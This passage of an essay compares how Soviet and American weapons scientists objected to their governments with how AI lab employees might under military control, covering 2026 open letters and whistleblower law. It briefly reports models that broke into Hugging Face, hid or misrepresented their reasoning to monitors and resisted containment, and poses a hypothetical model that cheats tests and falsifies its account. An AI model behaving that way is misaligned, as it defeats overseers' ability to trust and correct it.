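| Amnesty for political prisoners | July 1968 | The government pardoned about 140 people in February 1987 | 18½ years |
| A law ending arbitrary censorship | July 1968 | Press law of June 1990 | 22 years |
| Withdrawal from Afghanistan | January 1980 | The last troops left in February 1989 | 9 years |

These delays would be long even if Sakharov deserved all the credit, and he surely doesn't. The war in Afghanistan killed about 14,500 Soviet soldiers, and Gorbachev knew it was going badly without hearing so from a dissident. Sakharov probably helped make such demands familiar to educated people of Gorbachev's generation, but nobody can measure that. None of the three decisions was about nuclear weapons. The likeliest case of his influencing one that was, after 1968, is his advice on missile defence in 1987, when he had an audience abroad and a leader who was reading what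 he said.

### What protected Sakharov

Sakharov's rank gave him some protection. The Academy of Sciences never expelled him, and his institute kept him on its staff throughout his exile. Seventeen of its physicists visited him in Gorky, on 23 trips in all, and he published six scientific papers from there. His knowledge of secrets gave the government a reason to be careful with him, but also a reason never to let him emigrate. In 1974 it had deported the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who knew no weapons secrets.

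Sakharov credited attention from abroad with protecting him, writing in 1980 that "our only protection is the spotlight of public attention on our fate." Western presidents raised his case with Soviet leaders, and scientific societies made him an honorary member.

Sakharov's hunger strikes show what this foreign attention could achieve. In late 1981 he and Bonner fasted for 17 days until the KGB agreed to let her son's fiancée leave for the United States. In 1984 he fasted for Bonner's right to medical treatment abroad. Hospital staff held him for four months and force-fed him, at one stage by choking him until he opened his mouth. That strike failed, although the campaign abroad was bigger than ever. He started again the next year, and the government let her go. Foreign pressure could sometimes win an exit visa, but this was a much smaller concession than changing weapons policy.

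Yuri Orlov's case better shows what an ordinary employee could expect. In 1956, as a young physicist at Alikhanov's nuclear institute, he called for democracy at a party meeting and lost his job. Twenty years later he founded a group in Moscow to monitor whether the government kept its promises on human rights. In 1978 a court sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp and five in exile. Anatoly Marchenko, a labourer who had written about the camps, died after a long hunger strike in prison, eight days before Gorbachev telephoned Sakharov. Sakharov said that his own conditions were much better than those of his friends in camps and prisons.

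The closest equivalent to Sakharov in AI would be the head of a laboratory or a world-famous scientist. A government that left such a person alone might still prosecute an unknown engineer.

### Mirzayanov and the nerve agents

Mirzayanov had worked for about 25 years at the Moscow institute that developed Soviet chemical weapons. In his last years there he was responsible for hiding its work from foreign intelligence, which meant checking what escaped from its chimneys and drains. In September 1992, after the institute had dismissed him, he and another chemist, Lev Fyodorov, published an article in the weekly *Moscow News*. They revealed that the institute had created a new and very toxic nerve agent, one of the group now known as Novichok, while the government was negotiating a treaty to ban chemical weapons. The article did not include any formulas.

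Security officers arrested Mirzayanov on 22 October and held him for about a week and a half. They also questioned Fyodorov, but let him go because he had never had access to the programme. The trial opened behind closed doors in January 1994, and Mirzayanov spent several more weeks in jail for refusing to take part. Scientists' groups and Western diplomats took up his case. Vladimir Uglev, a chemist who had helped create the agents, threatened to publish the formulas if the court convicted him. The prosecution's lists of state secrets were themselves secret, and Russia's new constitution barred courts from applying unpublished rules. Prosecutors dropped the case in March 1994.

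Mirzayanov escaped partly because of when he spoke out. Russia had a fairly free press in 1992 and a new constitution in 1993, and its government badly wanted Western money. A chemist trying to publish the same article in 1982 would have needed a foreign newspaper to print it and would probably have gone to a labour camp.

His article changed what other governments knew about chemical weapons, as Pasechnik's defection had for biological weapons, but it did less to change the rules. The treaty Russia signed in January 1993 banned any poison meant as a weapon, but its lists of chemicals for inspectors to monitor left out the Novichok agents. The treaty's members added them in November 2019, 27 years after the article and 20 months after someone used one to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England. The poisoning probably did more than Mirzayanov to bring about that change.

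### Employees against their employers' Pentagon deals

AI researchers have so far spoken out under much easier conditions than Soviet weapons scientists did. In late February 2026, as the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on military use of Claude, employees of Google and OpenAI circulated an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*. They asked their own executives to refuse permission for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight.

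Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that the employees' open letter had more than 200 signatures on 27 February. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* soon reported more than 450, about half of them anonymous. By early March the total was 956, with 856 from Google and 100 from OpenAI, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

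Employees tried other routes at the same time. More than 100 Google AI staff wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who had already spoken in support of Anthropic's position (The Decoder). Employees of rival companies supported Anthropic's lawsuit in a court filing, each in a personal capacity (Fortune, 2026). A judge later ruled for Anthropic in one of its two cases, though Anthropic's own lawyers had already made the main arguments.

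The letter failed in its main aim, since both companies went on to make deals with the Pentagon. It may have encouraged OpenAI to insist on the limits it says its contracts contain, but executives who wanted to keep their staff and reputation had reasons to do that anyway.

Google employees had less influence in 2026 than in 2018, when they got the company to give up Project Maven. Fortune (2026) reported in May that organized resistance to Google's Pentagon deal was limited mainly to an open letter with about a thousand signatures. A source told the magazine that after Maven the company had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organize. A company can reduce its employees' influence by closing such channels, without dismissing or threatening anyone. A government laboratory could do this more thoroughly, because security rules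 would give it a respectable reason.

### A letter that employers endorsed

The largest letter of the year, *Pacing the Frontier*, had the employers' support. It appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. It had 1,134 signatures at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and more than 1,200 within a day. The signatories warned that AI might soon improve faster than people could understand or control, and that each company was under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing the whole field.

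The signatories did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the letter, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A junior researcher therefore took little risk by signing, and might even have pleased their employer.

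That makes the signatures weaker evidence of courage than those on *We Will Not Be Divided*, but they may still be sincere. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a rough count, based on LinkedIn's staff numbers, in which about 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. If managers had collected signatures as *Pravda* did, the shares would presumably have been much higher.

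So many people signed the letter partly because it asked for so little. Mowshowitz thinks this was the right tradeoff, since people could sign without agreeing on how bad the danger was or whether it was time to slow down. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, thought the letter understated the danger. He said that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it immediately. Soares has a point about the wording, but far fewer chief scientists would have signed a letter he was happy with.

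Trump rejected binding guardrails that September, but some state legislators were more sympathetic. In a statement dated 4 September on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the laboratories to agree immediately on a common framework for pacing. The employees had asked the government five weeks earlier to help the companies slow down, whereas the legislators addressed the companies directly.

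### The anonymous warnings of November

On 24 November Axios published a report based on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, writes that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Sources said these models were difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests. The most advanced sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version to satisfy the people monitoring them.

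Some sources thought the problems had technical solutions, some wanted the companies to stop training new models, and some favoured keeping the best models inside the companies and selling only limited products based on them. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Several employees feared that executives would put profits first.

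Readers can't check much of this. The sources are anonymous, some work outside the two companies, and Mills does not publish the test results behind their claims. But employees had good reasons to hide their names, and neither company's published reply denied that the models were hard to control.

Politicians responded quickly. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, who said that the public deserved to hear directly from these employees. Casar may be able to arrange this, because Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that their oversight plans include how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Committees can summon witnesses and ask for test results that newspaper readers never see.

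An effect on the companies is harder to find. Anthropic announced its training delay six days later, but its spokesperson had already told Axios about delays to pre-training for a recent model. If this was the same delay, the report can't have caused it.

| Public action in 2026 | People | Demand | Employers' response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *We Will Not Be Divided* | 956 by early March | Google and OpenAI should refuse the Pentagon's terms | Both made deals with the Pentagon | Perhaps some limits in OpenAI's contracts |
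| *Pacing the Frontier* | More than 1,200 | Washington should help develop tools to slow AI | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it | Support from state legislators; no binding federal limits |
| Interviews with Axios | More than two dozen | From keeping models internal to ending training | Both defended their precautions | Calls in Congress for testimony |

Employees had the most support when they asked someone other than their employer to act. The engineers who wrote to Google and OpenAI about the Pentagon wanted their own companies to give up business. In a nationalized laboratory, the government would be the employer, so every public letter would be more like theirs.

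### Whistleblower protection for AI employees

American whistleblower laws mostly protect private-sector employees who report illegal conduct. This leaves a gap for AI, because a company can build something very dangerous without breaking the law. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this gap in a letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and said that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns.

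California has gone furthest in writing a law for AI. Since January 2026, its Senate Bill 53 has forbidden frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to investigate. Large developers must also give staff an anonymous way to report inside the company. But the law mainly covers people whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so a pre-training researcher such as Coxon might not qualify. It also sets a high threshold, which *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An engineer who foresaw the break-in at Hugging Face would have had trouble arguing that the harm would reach that threshold.

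New York's general labour law is broader in this respect, because it protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no law has been broken.

Since August 2026, the European Union's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the EU's AI Act. Unlike California's AI law, the directive can protect someone who goes to the press. Unless the danger is imminent, the person must usually first report the problem to the authorities and wait at least three months without proper action. These rules help few frontier researchers, since most work in the United States, and they would help even fewer under military control. The AI Act does not apply to systems made exclusively for military or national security purposes, and the directive leaves national rules on classified information in place.

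Congress has not yet passed a federal law for AI whistleblowers. Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, either inside the company or to the government. The company could not force them into private arbitration. In June 2026 Grassley and a Democratic colleague proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

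Grassley tried in late September to pass the act without a formal vote, a move that a single senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes the act as still pending on 5 November. Lawmakers were still arguing at the end of that month over what to add to the defence bill. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would replace state frontier safety laws, including California's, with federal rules. The bill's Democratic author is reworking it so that stricter state laws would survive.

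Even under a good law, employees would still have to prove that they were punished for speaking out. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her dismissal had nothing to do with her objections. Neither outsiders nor colleagues who are thinking of objecting can tell who is right.

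### If the facts were classified

Nationalization alone could improve some researchers' legal position. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects disclosures of a "substantial and specific danger", but only by government employees. A researcher who joined the civil service could gain protection that most private AI employees lack, including for some disclosures to journalists. This protection would not apply if the laboratory belonged to an intelligence agency, which the act excludes, or if the information were classified.

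If the evidence is classified, the law allows whistleblowers to take it to only a few recipients. A federal employee can take it to an inspector general, an official who investigates misconduct inside an agency. A 1998 law also lets staff and contractors of intelligence agencies send an "urgent concern" to the congressional intelligence committees through their inspector general. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to pass it on.

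This procedure can work, but officials can obstruct it. In August 2019 an intelligence officer filed a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, and the inspector general found it credible. The acting director of national intelligence withheld the complaint from the congressional intelligence committees past the seven-day deadline. He released it to them in late September, after the dispute had become public, and the House later impeached Trump.

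Another limit of the 1998 law matters more for AI. An urgent concern can be a serious abuse, a violation of law or a false statement to Congress, but the definition excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters". Sakharov's 1961 note to Khrushchev would not have qualified, because he was objecting to what he thought was a terrible government decision, not accusing anyone of breaking a rule. Many AI researchers might have the same complaint.

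An employee who went to a reporter instead could be prosecuted under the Espionage Act and face up to ten years in prison on each count. A defendant generally can't argue that the public needed to know. In 2018 a court sentenced Reality Winner, a National Security Agency contractor, to five years and three months in prison for sending a news site one classified report.

Applied to the public actions of 2026, these rules would have very uneven effects:

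| Action | If the facts were classified |
|---|---|
| Stating publicly that AI should not conduct mass surveillance | Lawful if based on public facts, though people with clearances might need to submit the text for review |
| Revealing what the Pentagon had asked a company to accept | A crime if the terms were classified |
| Writing privately to the laboratory's chief scientist | Lawful if everyone involved had a clearance and a need to know |
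| Signing *Pacing the Frontier* | Mostly lawful, but reviewers might cut the statement that companies could be close to automating AI research |
| Telling Axios how unreleased models behaved in tests | A crime; the same evidence could go to an inspector general |

The letter *We Will Not Be Divided* is a borderline case. The disputed terms concerned "any lawful use" of AI in classified military operations, according to HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use*. But Anthropic could describe the dispute in public, so employees of other companies knew what to protest against. If the Pentagon had classified its demands, the same people could still lawfully have signed a letter against mass surveillance in general, but most of them would have had no reason to do so that week.

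Some secrecy already applies to private models. In his June order on voluntary testing, Trump told several agencies to develop a classified process for assessing frontier models (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Suppose a government test and a company's own test both show that a model deceives the people monitoring it. An employee who ran the company's test might lose their job for telling a reporter, while a colleague who learned of the deception from the classified results could go to prison for doing the same.

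## Whether evidence from a dictatorship applies to a democracy

Soviet weapons scientists couldn't turn to an independent court, a free press, voters or another employer. Perhaps they had little leverage because they lived under a dictatorship, in which case their record is a poor guide to state control in a democracy.

A democracy's own secret weapons programme is a better test of whether the Soviet evidence applies to democracies than more Soviet examples, which can't settle the question. One such programme was the Manhattan Project, in which the United States built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War.

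### From voluntary silence to Army control

American physicists had the most control over their discoveries before the government took much interest. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, spent 1939 and 1940 asking colleagues not to publish their results. The philosopher Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) describes two successes. Enrico Fermi withheld his finding that graphite would work in a reactor, and Louis Turner delayed a paper on the route to plutonium. A French team refused, and published evidence that a chain reaction was possible.

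Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish his graphite measurements. Ord thinks this probably pushed the Germans, who had measured graphite wrongly, towards heavy water, which was scarce. That may give Szilard too much credit, since Soviet physicists published accurate graphite measurements and the Germans apparently missed them.

In 1941 Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran American wartime research, brought President Roosevelt a British report that an atomic bomb was feasible, and mentioned that British scientists also advised on how to use it. Roosevelt reserved that question for himself and a small group of senior officials, including Bush. Bush then told the atomic scientists to help make the bomb and not to discuss policy. Ord calls this a large mistake, because the scientists were doing much of the best thinking about what the bomb would mean. The United States could have chosen otherwise,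 since Britain was also a democracy at war and let its scientists advise.

### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

Germany surrendered in May 1945, and many scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory lost their original reason for building a bomb. In June, a committee of seven chaired by the physicist James Franck sent a report to the government. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that secrecy could protect the American lead for only a few years, because the basic physics was common knowledge. The committee thought a surprise attack on Japan might destroy the trust needed for an international agreement. It recommended that the United States first demonstrate the bomb to foreign representatives in a desert or on a barren island.

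The Franck committee estimated that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later. The committee's foresight did not get it a hearing with Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. When Franck took the report to Washington, an aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge of the Chicago laboratory, attached a note complaining that the committee had ignored the lives the bomb might save. Nobody knows whether Stimson read any of the report.

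The government did listen to four other physicists: Compton, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. On 16 June these four, known as the Scientific Panel, reported that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. Their *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945) also disclaimed any "special competence" in political and military problems. The committee advising Stimson sided with them five days later, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Franck Report and Its Critics*. The physicists' view was defensible, since an invasion of Japan could have killed far more people than the bombs. But the officials already favoured using the bomb, so accepting this advice did not require them to change their minds.

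Szilard turned to collecting signatures. In his cover letter of 4 July 1945, he reminded colleagues that the world condemned Germans for keeping silent under the Nazis, and argued that American scientists would have less excuse because they risked much less. On the same day, General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser looking for something to use against Szilard. The researcher Gene Dannen has published that letter as *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*.

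Szilard's *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945) carried 70 signatures, including his own, and the date 17 July, one day after the first atomic test. It asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and rejected them. Groves insisted that it go through official channels. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) follows it from Compton to the Army and then to Groves, who held it until August. Stimson's assistant then filed it as secret, and Truman never saw it. (Ord writes that James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, blocked the petition, but he seems to have confused it with a memorandum that Szilard had given Byrnes that spring.)

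Another version of the petition gathered 67 signatures at Oak Ridge, the project's uranium site in Tennessee, before the Army stopped it. Officers said it was a security risk because it implied that a usable bomb existed. Most workers didn't know what they were making, so they could not have signed.

Szilard's petition to Truman might not have helped even if it had reached him. The historian Alex Wellerstein argues in *The Most Awful Responsibility* that Truman took no part in the decision to use the bomb.

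The war could explain some of this, because any government fighting for survival is impatient with objections. But the same scientists were much more successful soon after Hiroshima, when the bomb was no longer secret and Congress had to decide who would control atomic energy. They lobbied legislators and talked to newspapers, and a bill that would have given the military a large role failed. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put a civilian commission in charge.

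Many members of Congress had their own reasons to want civilian control, and the scientists failed to achieve their larger aim, international control of the bomb. Still, within a year they had helped to change a law, using means that they couldn't use in 1945 because of secrecy and that Sakharov never had at the Installation. This is good evidence that democracy gives researchers leverage, though it is also evidence that they can't use much of it while the facts are secret.

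### Oppenheimer's clearance

Oppenheimer's later career lets us examine the same question without a world war. In June 1945 he had given the government the advice it wanted. He had also dissuaded the physicist Edward Teller from circulating Szilard's petition at Los Alamos, telling him that scientists had no business applying political pressure. In October 1949 he chaired the committee that advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, but Truman approved the bomb three months later.

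The Atomic Energy Commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance in December 1953 and held a closed hearing the next spring. The FBI listened to his conversations with his lawyers, who could not see some of the classified evidence. In June 1954 the commissioners voted four to one against him, a day before the clearance would have expired. They had some grounds, since he admitted lying to security officers in 1943. But the Commission had known most of his history in 1947, when it let him keep his clearance, and since then he had opposed developing the hydrogen bomb, which powerful people wanted.

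In one respect the Soviet government was more tolerant than the American one. Sakharov argued privately against nuclear tests and missile defence for ten years and lost his clearance only after he published. Oppenheimer lost his in 1954 after advising against the hydrogen bomb through an official committee. But Oppenheimer went on running a research institute in Princeton and, unlike Sakharov, was not exiled. In 2022, 55 years after his death, the US Energy Department voided the decision to revoke his clearance.

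A more recent case concerned a purely technical question, whether aluminium tubes sought by Iraq were for a nuclear weapons programme. From April 2001 the CIA told the White House that they probably were. Energy Department scientists, probably the world's leading experts, disputed this immediately. *Science's Uncertain Authority in Policy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how the administration used the CIA's view anyway when it argued for war. A Senate committee published a thorough account in July 2004, more than a year after the invasion. Soviet scientists couldn't expect a public account of this kind, even a late one.

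American officials can also use scientists' prestige to weaken the checks on their own power. *Advice and Dissent*, a 1970s book on American science advisers, concludes that officials had learned to use the advisory system to mislead the public and Congress about the technical basis of their decisions. Elections and a free press work less well when officials filter the expert evidence that voters receive about those decisions.

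### Obstacles in both countries

| Obstacle | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders treat use as none of the scientists' business | Khrushchev's rebuke to Sakharov in 1961 | Bush's instruction in 1941 |
| Officials control the route to the leader | Sakharov depended on Kurchatov in 1958 | Groves held the petition |
| Few colleagues know enough to object | Compartmentalization at the Installation | Compartmentalization in the Manhattan Project |
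| The state withdraws a clearance | Sakharov, 1968 | Oppenheimer, 1954 |
| Security services watch critics | Informers and the KGB | Surveillance of Szilard and Oppenheimer |
| Critics face exile or a labour camp for their opinions | Sakharov and Orlov | No equivalent in these cases |
| Scientists can't campaign in public | Until the late 1980s | Only while the work was secret |
| Scientists can't leave for similar work abroad | Kapitsa, held from 1934 | Limits on people who know secrets |

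The first five obstacles arise inside a secret programme and were much the same in both countries. The last three affect people who take their objections outside it, and the Soviet Union treated those people far more harshly. The Soviet record should therefore be a fairly good guide to what happens to a memo inside a classified American AI project, but a poor guide to what a researcher could do after leaving.

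Even in a democracy, a scientist's departure from secret work can be kept quiet. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944, once he learned that Germany was no longer seriously trying to build a bomb. The authorities let him go on condition that he didn't tell his colleagues why.

### Whether the scientists misread Washington

Perhaps the American scientists played politics badly. *Leo Szilard's Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021), an essay in Palladium by the entrepreneur Zachary Lerangis, argues that Szilard expected expertise to bring authority in politics, as it did among physicists. In May 1945 he told Byrnes that scientists should advise the Cabinet directly on the bomb. Byrnes later wrote that Szilard's "desire to participate in policymaking" had made a bad impression on him.

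Lerangis contrasts him with Bush, who understood the government. In 1940 Bush wanted a new agency for weapons research that would report to the president. He first won over people in the armed forces, Congress and the administration, including Roosevelt's closest aide, and then got the president's approval in under ten minutes. He admitted that this bypassed the established channels, though he later refused to let scientists bypass his own.

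Lerangis and the analyst Samo Burja went further in a longer study, concluding that "in order to reliably affect decision-making, you must yourself be the decision-maker" (quoted in Langosco 2022, *The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb*). Their best example is Niels Bohr, one of the most famous physicists alive. In 1944 he urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb, hoping to avoid an arms race. Roosevelt told him he agreed, but the next month the two leaders decided to keep the project secret and put Bohr under surveillance.

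Langosco, an AI safety researcher, accepts that people who want influence need a good understanding of the institution they are dealing with, but he is not fully convinced that they must hold the power themselves. He agreed with a reader who replied that Bohr and Szilard had failed because the task was very hard, and that other scientists had succeeded when officials' interests were closer to their own.

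The reader's explanation fits the evidence better than poor political skill does. Bush got his agency from a president who wanted better weapons. In 1952 he still knew how Washington worked, but when he urged the State Department to postpone the first hydrogen bomb test, the test went ahead. Szilard's petition also failed, although he had sent it through the channels Groves insisted on.

Biological weapons provide a good counterexample to the strong claim. In 1969 the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson argued against them to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, and Nixon renounced them that November. Meselson was not the decision-maker, but he was asking Nixon to give up weapons of doubtful military use, which was a much easier request than Bohr's.

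Political skill can still help over a longer period. The Nuclear World's *Scientists and Politicians* suggests that scientists are often most effective when they create institutions. Szilard helped to found several after the war, including the federation that sent a delegation to Moscow in 1983, two decades after he died. Influence that takes this long can't help anyone trying to stop a particular bomb.

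### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

Ord warned in 2022 that the bomb was an imperfect guide to newer technologies because the world was not on the brink of total war, the technologies were not weapons, and companies might do much of the work. He hoped these differences would prevent an arms race. That hope looks weaker now that the Pentagon is competing for frontier models, but several of the differences still affect researchers' leverage.

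**Private companies built AI, which raises researchers' leverage.** An opinion column in Mint calls this the crucial difference, since the American government started the atomic project and oversaw all of it. The columnist adds that no senior officials have shown a full understanding of what the AI laboratories are doing. Officials who took over a laboratory would therefore depend heavily on its staff at first. The staff's wealth has a mixed effect on their leverage. Common Dreams reports that Anthropic's founders and employees together held $433 billion after its first day of public trading. People that rich can afford to resign, but may be reluctant to do anything that would lower the share price.

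**AI needs no uranium, which makes it easier for researchers to leave but harder for them to propose controls.** Separating uranium took about 60 percent of the Manhattan Project's budget by Ord's figures, so no physicist could leave and build a bomb elsewhere. A frontier model needs an enormous number of chips, but several companies and more than one country have them, so an AI researcher has other places to go. But uranium also gave scientists something practical to propose. Franck and colleagues thought rationing the ore might be the simplest form of international control. Inspectors can count chips and visit data centres, but they can't detect from abroad that a model has been copied, as they could detect an atmospheric test, so an AI researcher would find it harder to write a memorandum like Adamsky's.

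Models are easy to copy, which lowers researchers' leverage. A state that had a bomb design still needed a huge industry to produce material for each weapon, whereas a trained model needs only chips to run on. Easy copying also makes theft more damaging. Ord estimates that key ideas would leak within two months to two years even from a laboratory as well guarded as Los Alamos. Officials who believe this estimate will want to restrict what each researcher knows.

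**AI's civilian uses mostly raise researchers' leverage.** *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* describes scientists who worried that the Commission was allowing nuclear power reactors ever closer to cities. They petitioned for a public hearing on the Pilgrim reactor in Massachusetts, though this meant joining proceedings that could last for months. Nobody could demand such a hearing on a new warhead. Hospitals, banks and ordinary users will similarly see some of AI's faults, whatever the government classifies. But these users would also lose something if development stopped, and the armed forces can adapt a civilian model without telling the people who built it.

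**AI may not do what its owner wants, which raises researchers' leverage.** In 1942 Teller worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Oppenheimer took this to Compton, who thought it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run such a risk. The physicists immediately did more calculations and became convinced that it couldn't happen. Nobody told them to leave the matter to politicians. Officials accept scientists' judgment on whether a device is safe to test much more readily than on whether to drop it on a city. Many of AI researchers' warnings are technical, so they should get a better hearing than the Franck Report did, though the dispute over Iraq's aluminum tubes shows that they may not.

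### Missing dissent

The record of scientists' influence comes largely from famous people. Sakharov took part in five of the six Soviet appeals compared earlier, although the Installation employed many physicists over several decades. He wrote memoirs and had biographers. A junior colleague who objected to a test in 1962 without success might have left no record outside a security file.

Historians' interests make the problem worse. Wellerstein told the American Institute of Physics that historians of science have a "disciplinary bias" towards putting scientists at the centre of their stories. Ord acknowledges that his list of influential people favours those whose actions were easy to observe and those who turned out to matter.

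At least 20 of the 70 people who signed Szilard's petition in Chicago were junior scientists or research assistants. Two government lists sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important", often with the date they left the project, and Dannen thinks officials used them for retaliation. Ord says Groves had many signers fired. The museum says only that few continued in weapons work, some because they could not get a clearance and others because they objected to the work. Szilard himself was relatively unharmed, so anyone who judged the risk by his case would underestimate it.

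Silence is also easy to mistake for agreement. Scientists at Los Alamos produced no petition, but Oppenheimer had persuaded Teller not to circulate one. Lilli Hornig, a chemist there, thought the petition was a good idea but believed the military had already decided. When Compton had 150 scientists in Chicago polled that July, only 15 percent chose to use the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective. The largest group, 46 percent, chose a "military demonstration" in Japan followed by another chance to surrender. Compton took this as support for using the bomb, but some of that group may have meant something much closer to Franck's proposal.

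Censors removed some of the evidence too. *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) shows that the Manhattan Project cut political passages containing no technical secrets before the Franck Report came out in 1946. Someone had also inked over one sentence so heavily that Wellerstein could not read it until he found the original in 2014. The sentence expressed the fear that a surprise attack would lead other nations to see the United States as another Germany. Since this happened to the best-known protest in the American project, Soviet files are likely to have larger gaps.

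Unrecorded failures make scientists look more successful than they were. One of the six Soviet appeals clearly succeeded. If another 20 failed and left no record, the success rate would be one in 26. Some successes must also be unrecorded, such as when a physicist talked a minister out of a bad idea before anyone wrote it down. But people who had persuaded a government usually had good reason to say so in their memoirs, so unrecorded failures probably outnumber unrecorded successes.

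## Estimating the leverage that would remain, and what could protect it

Suppose that 50 of the 500 researchers at a frontier laboratory decide that a model now in training is unsafe. The laboratory trains it partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards for passing tests. The researchers have found that it passes some tests by cheating, then writes a false account of its reasoning for the people monitoring it. They want the training stopped until someone can fix this, but their managers want to continue.

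The example is invented, but Mills describes a similar argument at OpenAI and Anthropic. Mills also reports that models get better at gaming their rewards as they become more capable. How much the 50 researchers would achieve depends on who controls the laboratory.

### A private laboratory with military contracts

At a private company that sells to the Pentagon, researchers with a complaint take it to their manager and then to the chief executive. If the company signed the White House accord of September 2026, its auditor, its board committee and the internal oversight team described in Business Standard's *US AI accord* should also hear the complaint. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with much the same access as employees, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

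The chief executive can overrule the researchers, and the board can overrule the chief executive. The Pentagon can't normally order a company to keep training a model, but the government can make a pause expensive. Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* says the administration imposed export controls on a leading AI company earlier in 2026 with little or no justification. Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House task force on super intelligence, has said the administration would probably impose them again on a company that did not "cooperate".

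If all 50 stop work, the formula used earlier gives a delay of about 1.4 months, assuming people must still do 80 percent of the research. Competitors would gladly hire them.

AI researchers can also say publicly that they think the model is unsafe. If they reveal confidential details, they risk dismissal or a lawsuit, but not prison. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to the state's whistleblower law narrowed who qualifies, so it may not cover them. The broader federal bill still before Congress would protect them better.

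### A private laboratory doing classified work

If the government classifies the frontier work, only people with a clearance and a need to know can hear the researchers' complaint. American rules require a contractor's top manager and its security officers to hold clearances, but the company can formally exclude other directors from classified matters. Any excluded directors would still be responsible for supervising the chief executive, but neither they nor an evaluator without a clearance could be told why a tenth of the researchers wanted to stop.

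The agency that sponsors the work could also give the contract to another company if the chief executive agreed to stop. If the chief executive sided with the agency instead, officials could review the clearances of the most persistent researchers.

Stopping work would delay the project more here, because each replacement needs a clearance. If clearances add six months to the 18 assumed earlier, losing 50 people delays the project by 0.10 × 24 × 0.80, or about 1.9 months.

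Outside the laboratory, the researchers could say that they had resigned and that advanced AI worried them, but not that this model had misrepresented its reasoning. They could take the evidence to an inspector general, but the law on urgent concerns might not cover a disagreement about whether a risk is worth taking.

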